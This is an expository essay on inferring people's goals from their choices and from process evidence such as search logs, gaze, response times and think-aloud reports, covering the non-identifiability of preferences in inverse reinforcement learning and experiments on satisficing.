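# Process Evidence and Final Choices as Evidence about Decision Makers' Goals

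## Choices, goals and the record of how a decision was made

To work out a person's goals, people usually start with what that person chose. Psychologists and some economists also record how people decide, including what information they look up, where their eyes rest, how long they take to answer and what they say along the way. Developers of AI models can now collect similar evidence by reading the text a model writes before it answers and the numbers it computes internally. All these records are meant to help distinguish between very different decision makers who make the same choice.

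Suppose a shop's website lists six phones and a customer buys the cheapest. The shop's sales record would be the same under any of three explanations. The customer may want to spend as little as possible. They may look only at price out of habit, and would have preferred a better camera if they had compared cameras. Or they may have followed an advertisement straight to the cheapest phone and never seen the other five.

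A goal is what a decision maker is trying to bring about, such as keeping money in the bank or owning a good camera. Economists represent a goal as a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes, or a utility function, which scores them. AI researchers represent it as a reward function. A belief is what the decision maker takes to be true about the options and their consequences. A strategy, or decision rule, is the procedure that turns information into a choice. One strategy is to compare prices and take the cheapest phone. Another is to score each phone on price, camera and battery, add up the scores and take the phone with the highest total. The choice is the option the decision maker ends up taking.

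Goals and beliefs produce actions jointly, so an observer cannot read either of them off an action alone. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. The ordinary explanation combines a preference for drinking coffee with a belief that Starbucks has coffee and the office does not. But a Franz who dislikes coffee, and believes that a friend is waiting at Starbucks, takes the same walk. Likewise the buyer of the cheapest phone could care mostly about cameras, provided the buyer believes that all six cameras are equally good. (The ambiguity is general, and researchers have proved it formally.)

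### Inferring preferences from choices alone

The revealed preference method infers people's preferences from their choices alone. In the simplest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, option X counts as at least as good as option Y if the person chooses X from a set that also contains Y. The preference is strict if the person never chooses Y from a set that contains X. By this definition, if someone buys the cheapest of six phones once, that phone counts as at least as good as the other five.

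The definition is exact, but applying it requires someone to decide which options were in the set and how to describe them. If the buyer saw only one phone, the purchase shows only that the buyer preferred that phone to buying none. The Encyclopedia illustrates the problem of description with a dinner guest, Erna, who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but takes it when the basket also holds an orange. If the options are described only as "apple" and "no apple", adding an irrelevant orange reverses her preference. Her choices make sense once an observer knows that she likes apples and also wants to be polite.

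Economists disagree about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices. Dietrich and List define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only ways of redescribing behaviour. They defend mentalism, the view that these states are as real as electrons. Guala rejects both views and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs. Process research is closer to mentalism in one respect, because searching for a goal behind choices presupposes that the goal exists. A behaviourist could still use process records, but only to predict what a person will choose next.

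### What researchers record

Process evidence is any record of how a person reached a decision, as distinct from which option they chose. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, define it more narrowly, as "time-dependent, predecisional observations". Read strictly, that definition would exclude explanations people give after deciding, yet their survey of methods includes retrospective thought listing. The wider definition includes such explanations and leaves their reliability to be tested.

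Process data are worth collecting because a single choice can fit several theories at once, as Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011) point out. A person's pick between two gambles may agree with expected utility theory, with prospect theory (in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point) and with a rule of thumb such as avoiding the worst possible outcome. In the phone example, a log of the pages the customer opened would show whether the customer saw the other five phones. It would also distinguish a customer who read about cameras and batteries from one who read only prices. It might not distinguish the thrifty buyer from the habitual one, because both could read six prices and stop.

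Research on goals often uses four kinds of record. One is a record of how a person searches for information. The experimenter hides the facts about each option in envelopes or behind boxes on a computer screen, then notes which ones the person opens and in what order. The computer also records how long each box stays open. In a variant called active information search, the person gets only a bare description of the situation and has to ask for everything else, and the experimenter records the questions.

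A gaze record usually comes from a video camera that films light reflected by the cornea. Many current systems record more than a thousand images a second. Software sorts the resulting gaze positions into fixations, when the eye rests, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. Similar equipment can measure pupil width.

Response time is the interval between the appearance of the options and the person's answer. In a laboratory it is often a few seconds, but *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* reports differences of hours on eBay. Buyers and sellers there take longer to accept bad offers than good ones, and longer to reject good offers than bad ones.

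For a verbal report, the researcher records and transcribes what a person says about a decision, then sorts the statements into categories. The person may talk while deciding, which is called a think-aloud protocol, or answer questions afterwards. Under the most influential think-aloud instructions, by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, people practise on unrelated tasks first and are not asked to explain their thoughts.

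The second edition of *A Handbook of Process Tracing Methods* has chapters on other sources of process evidence, including computer mouse movements, sweating, facial expressions and brain imaging.

The oldest of these methods came into decision research from the study of problem solving, where in the 1960s and 1970s Simon, Allen Newell and others had people think aloud while working on logic and chess problems. In 1976 John Payne combined thinking aloud with an information board, on which people looked up facts about the options one card at a time. Mouselab later put the board on a computer. It hides information in boxes on a screen and logs which boxes a person opens, in what order and for how long. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (2012), in *The Mouselab system*, an appendix to their 1993 book, name information search and verbal protocols as the two kinds of process tracing that had interested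 decision researchers most. According to MouselabWEB's *Research Applications*, a later browser version has run experiments in the laboratory and on the internet since the summer of 2004. Eye tracking developed separately. Early devices sat on the eyeball, precise infrared trackers arrived in the 1970s, and Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026), in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, describe software that now estimates gaze through an ordinary webcam. Webcam tracking is less accurate. The average error of WebGazer, the first such package, is about 4.2 degrees of visual angle, or more than twelve letters of normal text, compared with roughly half a degree, or 1.4 letters, for a laboratory tracker. That may be accurate enough to tell which of a few large pictures a shopper is looking at, but not which line in a table of specifications. Response times have become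 the easiest record to collect, since online experiments log them routinely and marketplaces produce them without any experiment. One set of eBay data from 2012 and 2013 covers millions of bargaining exchanges.

### Four questions to ask of any record

How much a reader can learn about a decision maker's goal from a record depends on whether the record captures the decision process, whether recording changes that process, whether the decision maker can shape the record, and which assumption the reader uses to infer the goal from the process.

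Every method of recording how people decide misses part of the process. A search log shows what a person looked up but not how they weighed it. Eye-tracking research commonly assumes that people are processing whatever they look at, but Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues describe this assumption as still under critical examination, and people can reach the bottom of a page without taking in a word. Thinking aloud works best when the thoughts are already verbal. In their 2011 review, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people's choices agree with prospect theory but their spoken thoughts hardly ever mention gains, losses or a reference point. They suspect that most researchers would keep the theory and dismiss the transcripts, and they object that a theory claiming to describe the process should have to account for both. The objection seems right, but it does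 not settle what the missing remarks mean. People may have thought in terms of gains and losses without saying so, or they may have decided in some other way and happened to pick the same gambles. To tell which, a researcher has to know whether thinking aloud would have revealed thoughts about gains and losses if people had had them.

Reactivity is the change in a decision process caused by recording it. A grid with all six prices in one row encourages shoppers to compare prices, even those who would otherwise have read the product pages one by one. Studies of active information search suggest such an effect, because people who have to ask for information often never ask about probabilities, which the standard gambling experiment provides upfront. The 2017 survey includes reactivity in a broader category, distortion risk, along with the pressure people feel when they know a camera or microphone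 is on and the strangeness of deciding inside a brain scanner. It rates the common methods from low to high risk, but the ratings are mostly informed judgement because, as the survey reports, nobody has systematically studied the distortion for most of the methods.

Reactivity can occur without intention, but a person who knows about the record and has something to gain may also distort it on purpose. In *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2023) consider a buyer who turns down an offer at $30 in the hope of a lower one. If the item is worth $50 to the buyer, refusing means passing up a gain of $20, and the buyer will probably hesitate. If it is worth $35, only $5 is at stake and the buyer refuses quickly. A seller who notices the hesitation can keep the next price high, so a buyer who values the item highly has a reason to refuse quickly.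 In their experiments, buyers did speed up when they knew that sellers could see their timing, but their response times still reflected how much they were giving up. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that hurrying has a drawback, because people who hurry make more mistakes. It is hard to see what similar drawback would deter people from giving a flattering account of their own reasons, so verbal reports look weaker than response times in this respect. Gaze records are protected in a different way, because a remote camera can collect them without the person's awareness.

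A linking assumption connects a process record to a strategy or a goal. Examples are "people look longest at what matters most to them" and "people answer slowly when they are close to indifferent". Without such an assumption, we can't infer a strategy or a goal from a record of 2.4 seconds. The assumption about slow answers is based on a theory in which noisy evidence for the options builds up until there is enough to decide, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. Yet Konovalov and Krajbich also cite findings that people take longer over lotteries with more possible outcomes, so a slow answer may reflect a complicated question rather than indifference.

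Researchers can test a linking assumption when they know the goal from some other source. In the bargaining experiments, the researchers assigned each buyer a value for the item, so they could check the response times against those values. Outside a laboratory, researchers rarely have known values to check against. A researcher who applies the assumption to ordinary shoppers must assume that it still holds when the values are the shoppers' own. Tests are scarce even in the laboratory. The 2017 survey's first recommendation for the field is to do more of them, because many models make predictions about the process that researchers often do not test directly.

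### From a strategy to a goal

Even when we know exactly which strategy a decision maker used, we may not know their goal. Kohli and Jedidi cite a 2007 study by Yee and colleagues in which about two-thirds of the subjects evaluated smartphones with lexicographic rules, which compare the phones on the most important feature and move to the next feature only to break a tie. Suppose that search logs and a long run of purchases show conclusively that a buyer uses a lexicographic rule with price at the top. The buyer may want to save money. They may instead think that any of the phones will do and want to decide quickly, using price because it is the quickest feature to compare. Or they may have to defend the purchase to someone at home and choose the cheapest phone because that is easy to justify.

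In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) proposed that people also have goals for the process of choosing: to decide accurately, to spend little effort, to feel little unpleasant emotion and to be able to justify the outcome easily. According to *Boundaries of Constructive Choice* (Affonso, Janiszewski and Bettman, 2021), harder decisions discourage search when the goals of being accurate and saving effort are both active. A short search record is therefore poor evidence that a person did not care about the features left unread, because they may have given up because the decision was hard.

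Researchers can test between candidate goals by changing the situation so that each goal would lead to different behaviour. If the website adds a trustworthy overall score to every phone, a buyer who wanted to save effort can sort by score as quickly as by price and may well stop buying the cheapest, while a buyer who wanted to save money has no reason to change. Other changes don't separate every pair of goals. If an employer pays the bill and nobody will ask about it, the buyer who wanted to save money and the buyer who wanted a choice they could defend may both choose a more expensive phone, so that test cannot tell them apart.

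The buyer may also have had no settled goal. Bettman and colleagues argued that people often lack well-defined preferences and construct them during the decision, using strategies that depend on the task. A shopper who had never considered how much a better camera was worth may have settled on an amount only because the website listed the prices first.

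## Why the same choices fit many different goals

The thrifty buyer and the habitual buyer of the cheapest phone have different goals and decide in different ways. An observer who knew how a buyer decides could use the purchase to narrow down the goal. Methods in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, usually assume that people act optimally for their goals, or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They proved, for a general model of behaviour, that an observer who knows neither a person's goal nor how the person decides can't narrow down either one. They then argued that preferring simple explanations, the rule known as Occam's razor, does not solve the problem.

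### Policies, rewards and planners

A policy, written π, lists what a person would do in every situation, or state. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes everything that affects how the person's wants lead to actions, including strategy, mistaken beliefs and lapses of self-control. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if together they produce it. The observer has to find the compatible pair that describes the person.

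The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. The theorem means that someone who buys the cheapest phone could have any goal, including owning the most expensive one.

Choices alone do not rule out this planner, though it seems contrived because hardly anyone decides by ignoring what they want. With more believable planners, too, the same choices fit many different goals.

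### Two purchases, five explanations

Suppose a buyer shops once before payday and once after it, and each time can buy a cheap phone or an expensive one. The two times are the states, and the two purchases are the actions. The buyer's whole policy is to buy the cheap phone before payday and the expensive phone after it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three compatible pairs they call degenerate. The first pairs the indifferent planner, which ignores the reward function and returns the policy, with a reward of zero for everything. This buyer wants nothing and shops by fixed routine. The second pairs the greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function M that gives 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to any other action. This buyer is perfectly rational and wanted exactly the two purchases they made. The third pairs the anti-greedy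 planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −M. This buyer hated both purchases and always chooses what they want least.

| Pair | Before payday: reward for cheap, expensive | After payday: reward for cheap, expensive | How the planner picks | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows a fixed list | Cheap, then expensive |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest reward | Cheap, then expensive |
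| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest reward | Cheap, then expensive |

Two ordinary explanations also fit the purchases. In the first, the buyer wants to save money on both occasions and does so before payday, but loses self-control once there is money in the account. In the second, the buyer wants the expensive phone on both occasions but loses their nerve when the account is low. The two explanations give the buyer opposite goals and planners that fail on opposite occasions. A friend who believed the first might offer to look after the buyer's bank card on payday, while a friend who believed the second might lend the buyer money the week before.

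### Why watching for longer does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's complete policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise. Such an observer can predict every choice, so seeing more choices adds no information. Ten more paydays would bring ten more cheap phones and ten more expensive ones, as all five explanations predict. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if one predicted it better than the other.

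In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post, Armstrong compares this with a theory of physics in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. The angel theory and general relativity make the same predictions, so no experiment could tell them apart and a physicist could use either. Goals are different, because anyone who acts on a person's behalf will act differently depending on which goal they attribute to that person. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and does not take heroin. An AI system might infer that drinking coffee is a lapse and help the person drink less, or it might equally infer that avoiding heroin is the lapse, since people who try heroin tend to keep wanting it.

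Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm as regret, the gap between the best result available to the person and the result they get. They apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that an assistant who knows nothing about the planner can't rule out regret of at least half the largest possible amount, whatever the assistant does. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference they had submitted the paper to, thought this part added little to Everitt's theorem and that the real novelty was the result about simplicity.

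Most of the ambiguity disappears when the observer knows the planner. Suppose choices are noisy in a known way, and the observer also knows how each action changes the situation and how the person discounts the future. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates Magnac and Thesmar's (2002) result from economics that choice frequencies then determine the reward function up to a term that depends only on the state. The buyer's choice frequencies would show how much more the buyer values one phone than the other on each occasion, but not how much the buyer enjoys payday itself. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further assumption that removes this gap, namely that some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state.

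But knowing the planner is not always enough. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Psychologists model this reversal as hyperbolic discounting. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that the behaviour of people who discount this way does not generally reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy for them.

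### Why simplicity does not help

When two theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for a compatible pair into a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is about as simple as a compatible pair can be. For the greedy pair, the extra lines are a loop that finds the action with the highest reward and a test that returns 1 if an action matches the policy.

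Reversing a pair also adds very little to the program's length, because it takes only two minus signs. The program for a buyer who wants to save but lapses after payday is almost exactly as long as the program for a buyer who wants to spend but lapses before payday.

How much of this is proven depends on how long "a few extra lines" can be. Program length varies with the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true account of a person is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if converting a compatible pair into a degenerate or reversed one never lengthens the shortest program by more than c. They prove that in any such language the degenerate pairs lie within c of the minimum length, and reversing a pair changes its length by at most c. They do not prove that c is small for any particular language, but leave that to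 intuition. The NIPS reviewer raised a similar worry about the draft, that a large constant would have let an enormous number of pairs count as among the simplest. The worry does not seem serious, because in ordinary programming languages the conversions are short and a description of everything a person would ever do is very long.

They also conjecture, and argue informally, that any account of a person that people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate pairs. A reasonable account would have to include every bias in the right amount. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is reasonable. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known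 puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

A preference for simplicity can't pick out the reasonable account whether or not the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is true, the preference leads to wrong answers. If it is false, the reasonable account is among the simplest, but so are its exact opposite and all three degenerate pairs.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising slow programs does not exclude the indifferent pair, and does not exclude the other two if the planner can read the reward function's program. The reason for such a penalty is that the greedy planner has to run the whole policy once for every available action. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because each degenerate pair has one half that is almost empty. Requiring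 both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other degenerate pairs could divide the complexity in any proportion, and they see no principled reason for the requirement.

### Would seeing inside settle it?

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and must call or fold. She loses only if her opponent Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, read his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. An observer who sees only her behaviour cannot tell which goal she has, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

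They then write two programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice they were dealing with, provided the variables were named accurately. If the number labelled as Alice's chance of winning were really Bob's, the second program would call when Bob looked likely to lose, as a player who wanted money would.

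An eye tracker that showed whether Alice studied the cards or Bob's face would help distinguish the two programs. But a third Alice might study Bob's face, conclude that he is bluffing, and call because she wants the money. An observer who infers from her gaze that she likes Bob has to assume that she believed his confidence was real.

Armstrong generalises the point in another online post, *Learning human preferences*, and distinguishes three levels of access to a decision maker. With black-box access, an observer can find out what the decision maker does in any situation. With white-box access, the observer can also follow the algorithm and see which parts send information to which. Structured white-box access adds labels for the parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Complete access at one level does not give the observer complete knowledge of the next.

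A wiring diagram might show observations feeding into two parts, which both feed into a third part that issues actions. An observer could label the first two parts "beliefs" and "preferences", then swap the labels, and the wiring would fit just as well. The observer can also choose where to draw the boundaries between the parts. If the action selector is drawn so large that beliefs and preferences shrink to wires, the result is almost exactly the indifferent planner. If "preferences" takes up nearly everything, the result is the greedy or the anti-greedy pair.

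One commenter objected that a hockey game is much easier to describe if each team's goals are separated from the rest of its behaviour, because the teams switch ends for the second period. Armstrong conceded that goals might turn out to be easy to find this way and said the question needed empirical work. The commenter may well be right that the shortest program for a hockey team has a distinct part for its goal. But an observer could still put the whole program, including that part, inside an indifferent planner, so the program's shortness does not determine which part to label as the goal.

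Another commenter asked whether preferences have to be a part of the decision maker at all. They might instead be a function that onlookers compute from many parts, and that nothing inside the decision maker computes. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a decision maker, and thought they might become a natural category once people had put effort into defining them. This is a good objection to any search for a single preference module in a brain or a program, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity, because onlookers could compute many different functions from the same parts and would have to choose one.

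Armstrong's remedy is to add assumptions about preferences, for instance that they change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Each assumption rules out some labellings. These are linking assumptions, and observing the decision maker's internal workings more closely does not supply them.

### Inferring goals and planning limits together

Several research groups have since tried to infer both a planner and a reward function from the same behaviour, or one with the other held fixed. Each adds an assumption excluded from the impossibility result.

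Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how simulated decision makers plan their moves through small mazes with rewards in some squares. Some of the decision makers were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. The researchers assumed that each one plans the same way in similar mazes. They also either assumed that it plans nearly optimally or supplied its true rewards in some of the mazes. They scored the inferred rewards by how much true reward an ideal planner would earn by following them. On average, the planner earned 89.5% of the maximum when some true rewards were supplied, 86.4% when near-optimality was assumed, and 79.7% when the researchers simply assumed noisy rationality.

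Shah and colleagues also removed the near-optimal starting point and let the network learn the planner and rewards together. For a decision maker who acted optimally, this version predicted 72.4% of actions in new mazes, compared with 63.6% for the version with the starting point. But acting on the rewards it inferred achieved only 2.6% of the maximum reward, compared with 88.5% for the other version. The version that predicted behaviour better had learned almost nothing about the goal, a failure that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has found someone's goal.

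*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses no explicit planner. It trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, and the model learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The model reached nearly the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. The method assumes that the people it is later applied to behave like those in the training examples, and that somebody knew the true rewards in those examples. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a method for teaching robots from a few demonstrations, instead specifies the planner in advance. It assumes that the demonstrator plans both tasks and movements with limited rationality, then searches for an intention that would have produced the demonstration.

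In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) inferred what drivers overlook. They assumed that the drivers' rewards were known and that the biases came from a short list, which included a tendency to ignore ice. From the routes of 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones well, and the bias about parked cars less well. They left inferring rewards and biases together for future work.

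Banerjee and colleagues also tried to explain a driver who ignores ice as one who pays full attention but likes driving on it. The best-fitting version was more erratic than the original driver, mostly avoided an ice patch that the original often crossed, and sometimes failed to reach its destination. This failure of a wrong planner to fit the behaviour is not a counterexample to Armstrong and Mindermann, because they allowed only a few adjustments, such as a bonus for driving on ice, more random choices and a different discount rate. Behaviour can separate explanations when researchers consider only a few, but they have to justify that short list on grounds other than the behaviour.

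Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model infers a reward function and how many steps ahead the person was planning at each moment. It assumes that the same reward function applies at every planning depth, and that foresight has a limit that varies with the situation. The model predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. A model that copied actions without inferring any reward predicted more of both, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

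The two methods inferred similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. This is some evidence that the inferred goal does not depend heavily on how far ahead people plan. But it is not evidence against more radical alternatives, because both methods assume that people try to get more reward rather than less. Kim and colleagues call the inferred planning depth a proxy, and propose to test it by putting people under time pressure or recording their brain activity. The inferred depth correlated modestly with questionnaire scores for anxiety (−0.30), but when they took task performance into account, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant.

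All of these assumptions are approximations, and an error in the assumed planner can cause an error in the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human decision making will be entirely correct, so researchers need to know how much error an inference can tolerate. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that, when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the planner can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

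### What a process record can exclude

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also covers search logs if opening a box in Mouselab counts as an action. The log and the purchase then form one longer policy, and for any goal, some planner would open those boxes in that order and then buy that phone.

The log still rules out some planners that the purchase alone would have allowed. For example, if the customer opened only the price boxes on a screen, the log rules out a planner that compares the cameras on that screen. To conclude that the customer does not care about cameras, an observer needs a further assumption, such as that people look up the facts that matter to them. That assumption fails for a customer who already knows the cameras.

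Researchers can test such an assumption against goals they assign to participants, as in the bargaining experiments. Shah and colleagues and Schwarzer and colleagues took the same approach by using known rewards. The test works only if participants adopt the assigned goal, rather than trying to finish early or please the experimenter.

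## What people look at before choosing among options

A customer who buys one of six phones may have rejected each of the other five or never seen it. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, note that choosing one option over another shows a preference when people have complete information, but otherwise may mean only that they did not know a better option was available. A record of what the customer looked at can help tell these cases apart, and the order of the look-ups is also evidence about the customer's strategy.

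### Stopping at a good enough option

In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed that people often look through their options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. This is called satisficing, whereas maximising means examining every option and taking the best. Dean's lecture *Search and Satisficing* (2017) gives the example of a buyer who wants an automatic car with a five-star safety rating for under $10,000. The buyer walks through the lot and buys the first car that qualifies, even though the next one might be the same model for $1,000 less. If no car qualifies, the buyer goes back to the best one.

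Satisficing can be the best way to pursue a goal when looking is costly. Suppose that examining one more option costs k, that the buyer knows how the options' values are distributed, and that the buyer can always return to an earlier option. Another look is worthwhile if the expected improvement on the best option so far is greater than k. The two are equal at a value u* that satisfies

k = ∫ (u − u*) f(u) du, with the integral running from u* upwards,

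where f(u) is the probability density of an option having value u. Dean works backwards from the last option to show that the buyer should use the same u* throughout, however many options remain. If values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $4, the expected improvement on u* is 4e^(−u*/4). A buyer for whom each look costs 33 cents' worth of effort should then stop at about $10, and a buyer for whom it costs a dollar should stop at about $5.50. So someone who settles for a mediocre car may have modest tastes, or may just find looking expensive.

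### Why final choices cannot test for satisficing

Suppose a shopper always looks at phones A, B and C in that order and buys the first one that is good enough. The shopper likes C best and A least, and considers only B and C good enough. Offered all three, the shopper passes over A and buys B without looking at C. The shopper also buys B from either pair that includes it, and buys C when offered only A and C. A maximiser who preferred B to C and C to A would make the same choices, so an observer who took the shopper for a maximiser would get the preference between B and C backwards.

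If the order of search can change between occasions, satisficing is consistent with any choices. The observer can suppose that every phone was good enough and that the shopper happened to see the purchased one first.

### Paying for provisional choices

*Enhanced Choice Experiments* (Caplin and Dean, 2010) describes a way to record what people would choose at each moment while they are still looking. Participants can select any option at any time and change their selection freely. The computer then picks a random moment and pays out whatever option the participant had selected at that moment. Because any moment might count, participants have a reason to keep their selection on the best option they have found so far.

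A switch from one option to another is better evidence of preference than a final choice, because the participant must have seen both options. The record can also show that a participant is not satisficing. A satisficer switches only to options of higher value, and stops searching if and only if the selected option's value is above some fixed level.

Suppose the options are worth $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10. A participant who selects $2, then $4, then $8 and stops could have any stopping level between $4 and $8. One who selects $2, $6, $8 and then $10 must have a level above $8, because they kept searching after finding $8. Each sequence is consistent with satisficing, but one person with a fixed level could not have produced both. A single switch from a higher-value option to a lower-value one would also contradict the model.

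In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin ran the experiment with students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money written as a calculation in words, such as "seven plus three minus two". The researchers knew which option was best, assuming that everyone prefers more money, but the students had to do the arithmetic to find out. The lists had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each calculation had either three or seven additions and subtractions.

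In the ordinary version, where only the final choice counted, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round. Another 76 students did the version with provisional choices, in which the random moment fell within the first two minutes.

| Options | Operations in each sum | Missed the best: ordinary version | Missed the best: provisional choices | Estimated stopping level |
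|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.84 |

When students in the provisional version chose among 40 long sums, they ended up with the best option in fewer than a quarter of rounds. An observer who took the final choice as the student's favourite of all 40 would usually have been wrong. But about 86% of the selections in those rounds were consistent with students always switching to something better. Because the researchers knew what every option was worth, this result directly tests the linking assumption that a switch reveals a preference.

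To test the stopping rule, Caplin and colleagues estimated one level for each kind of list, with some random variation from decision to decision. These levels accounted for about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and 78% when they were long, compared with 50% for stopping at random. The levels were lower for longer sums, as expected if each look takes more effort. They were also higher for longer lists, which the formula for u* does not predict. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may have been following a habit from everyday life, where searching a large selection for longer also teaches them what is available.

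Supposing that the students examined every option but made arithmetic mistakes does not explain the results well. The researchers had to assume very large mistakes to explain the final choices this way, and even then the model predicted that students would miss the best of 40 long sums only 44% of the time. They actually missed it 81% of the time. The model also predicted more switches to worse options than the students made. A fixed time limit does not explain the results either, since students whose first selection was valuable stopped early.

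Paying for provisional choices affected how people searched. Averaged equally over the six kinds of list, the failure rate was 33.7% in the ordinary version, 39.5% in the ordinary version with a two-minute limit, and 43.6% with provisional choices. The extra failures make sense because an improvement found late in the round is less likely to be the choice that counts. An ideal searcher would also have lowered the stopping level as time passed, but the researchers found no sign that students did. This fits Simon's idea of satisficing as a rule of thumb better than a precise calculation of whether further search is worthwhile.

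### Eye movements and a hybrid stopping rule

*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) presents evidence against satisficing. The researchers asked 41 hungry Caltech students to rate 70 snacks from −5 to 5, then to choose from pictures of 4, 9 or 16 snacks within three seconds. Each student could eat the snack they chose in one randomly drawn round. An eye tracker recorded which snacks they looked at, including ones they never came close to choosing. A record of provisional choices would not include those snacks.

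The chance that students stopped looking rose gradually with the rating of the snack they were looking at and never exceeded 50%, even in the first two seconds, when they still had time to look further. If they had stopped at the first snack above some rating, the chance would have jumped from about zero to 100% at that rating. The chance of stopping also rose steadily with each new snack, whereas it would have jumped at the end if students had looked at as many snacks as time allowed and then picked the best. Reutskaja and colleagues favoured a hybrid rule, in which the chance of stopping increases with both the time spent and the value of the best snack seen so far.

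The gradual rise alone is weak evidence against satisficing. If one student stops at a rating of 2 and another at 4, their average will rise gradually even though each has a sharp threshold. Caplin and colleagues also allowed the stopping level to vary at random, so their version of satisficing predicts a gradual rise too. It is harder to explain why students so often kept looking after seeing a snack they had rated near the top of the scale. They may have held out for something better because a glance at a snack took only about a third of a second, much less than adding up a long sum. The findings of both experiments may therefore hold for their own tasks, and how someone searches through snacks may tell us little about how they would search for a car.

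### Reading a strategy from the order of look-ups

When options are laid out in a table, the order in which a person opens the boxes can suggest how they compare the options. An option-wise move goes from one fact about an option to another fact about the same option, such as from a phone's price to its camera. An attribute-wise move goes to the same fact about a different option, such as from one phone's price to another's. We would expect someone who scores each phone as a whole to make mostly option-wise moves, and someone who uses a lexicographic rule to make mostly attribute-wise ones.

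In 1976 John Payne introduced an index that summarises these moves. In its usual form, it is the number of option-wise moves minus the number of attribute-wise moves, divided by the total of the two. It runs from −1, when every move is attribute-wise, to +1, when every move is option-wise. Moves that change both the option and the attribute do not count.

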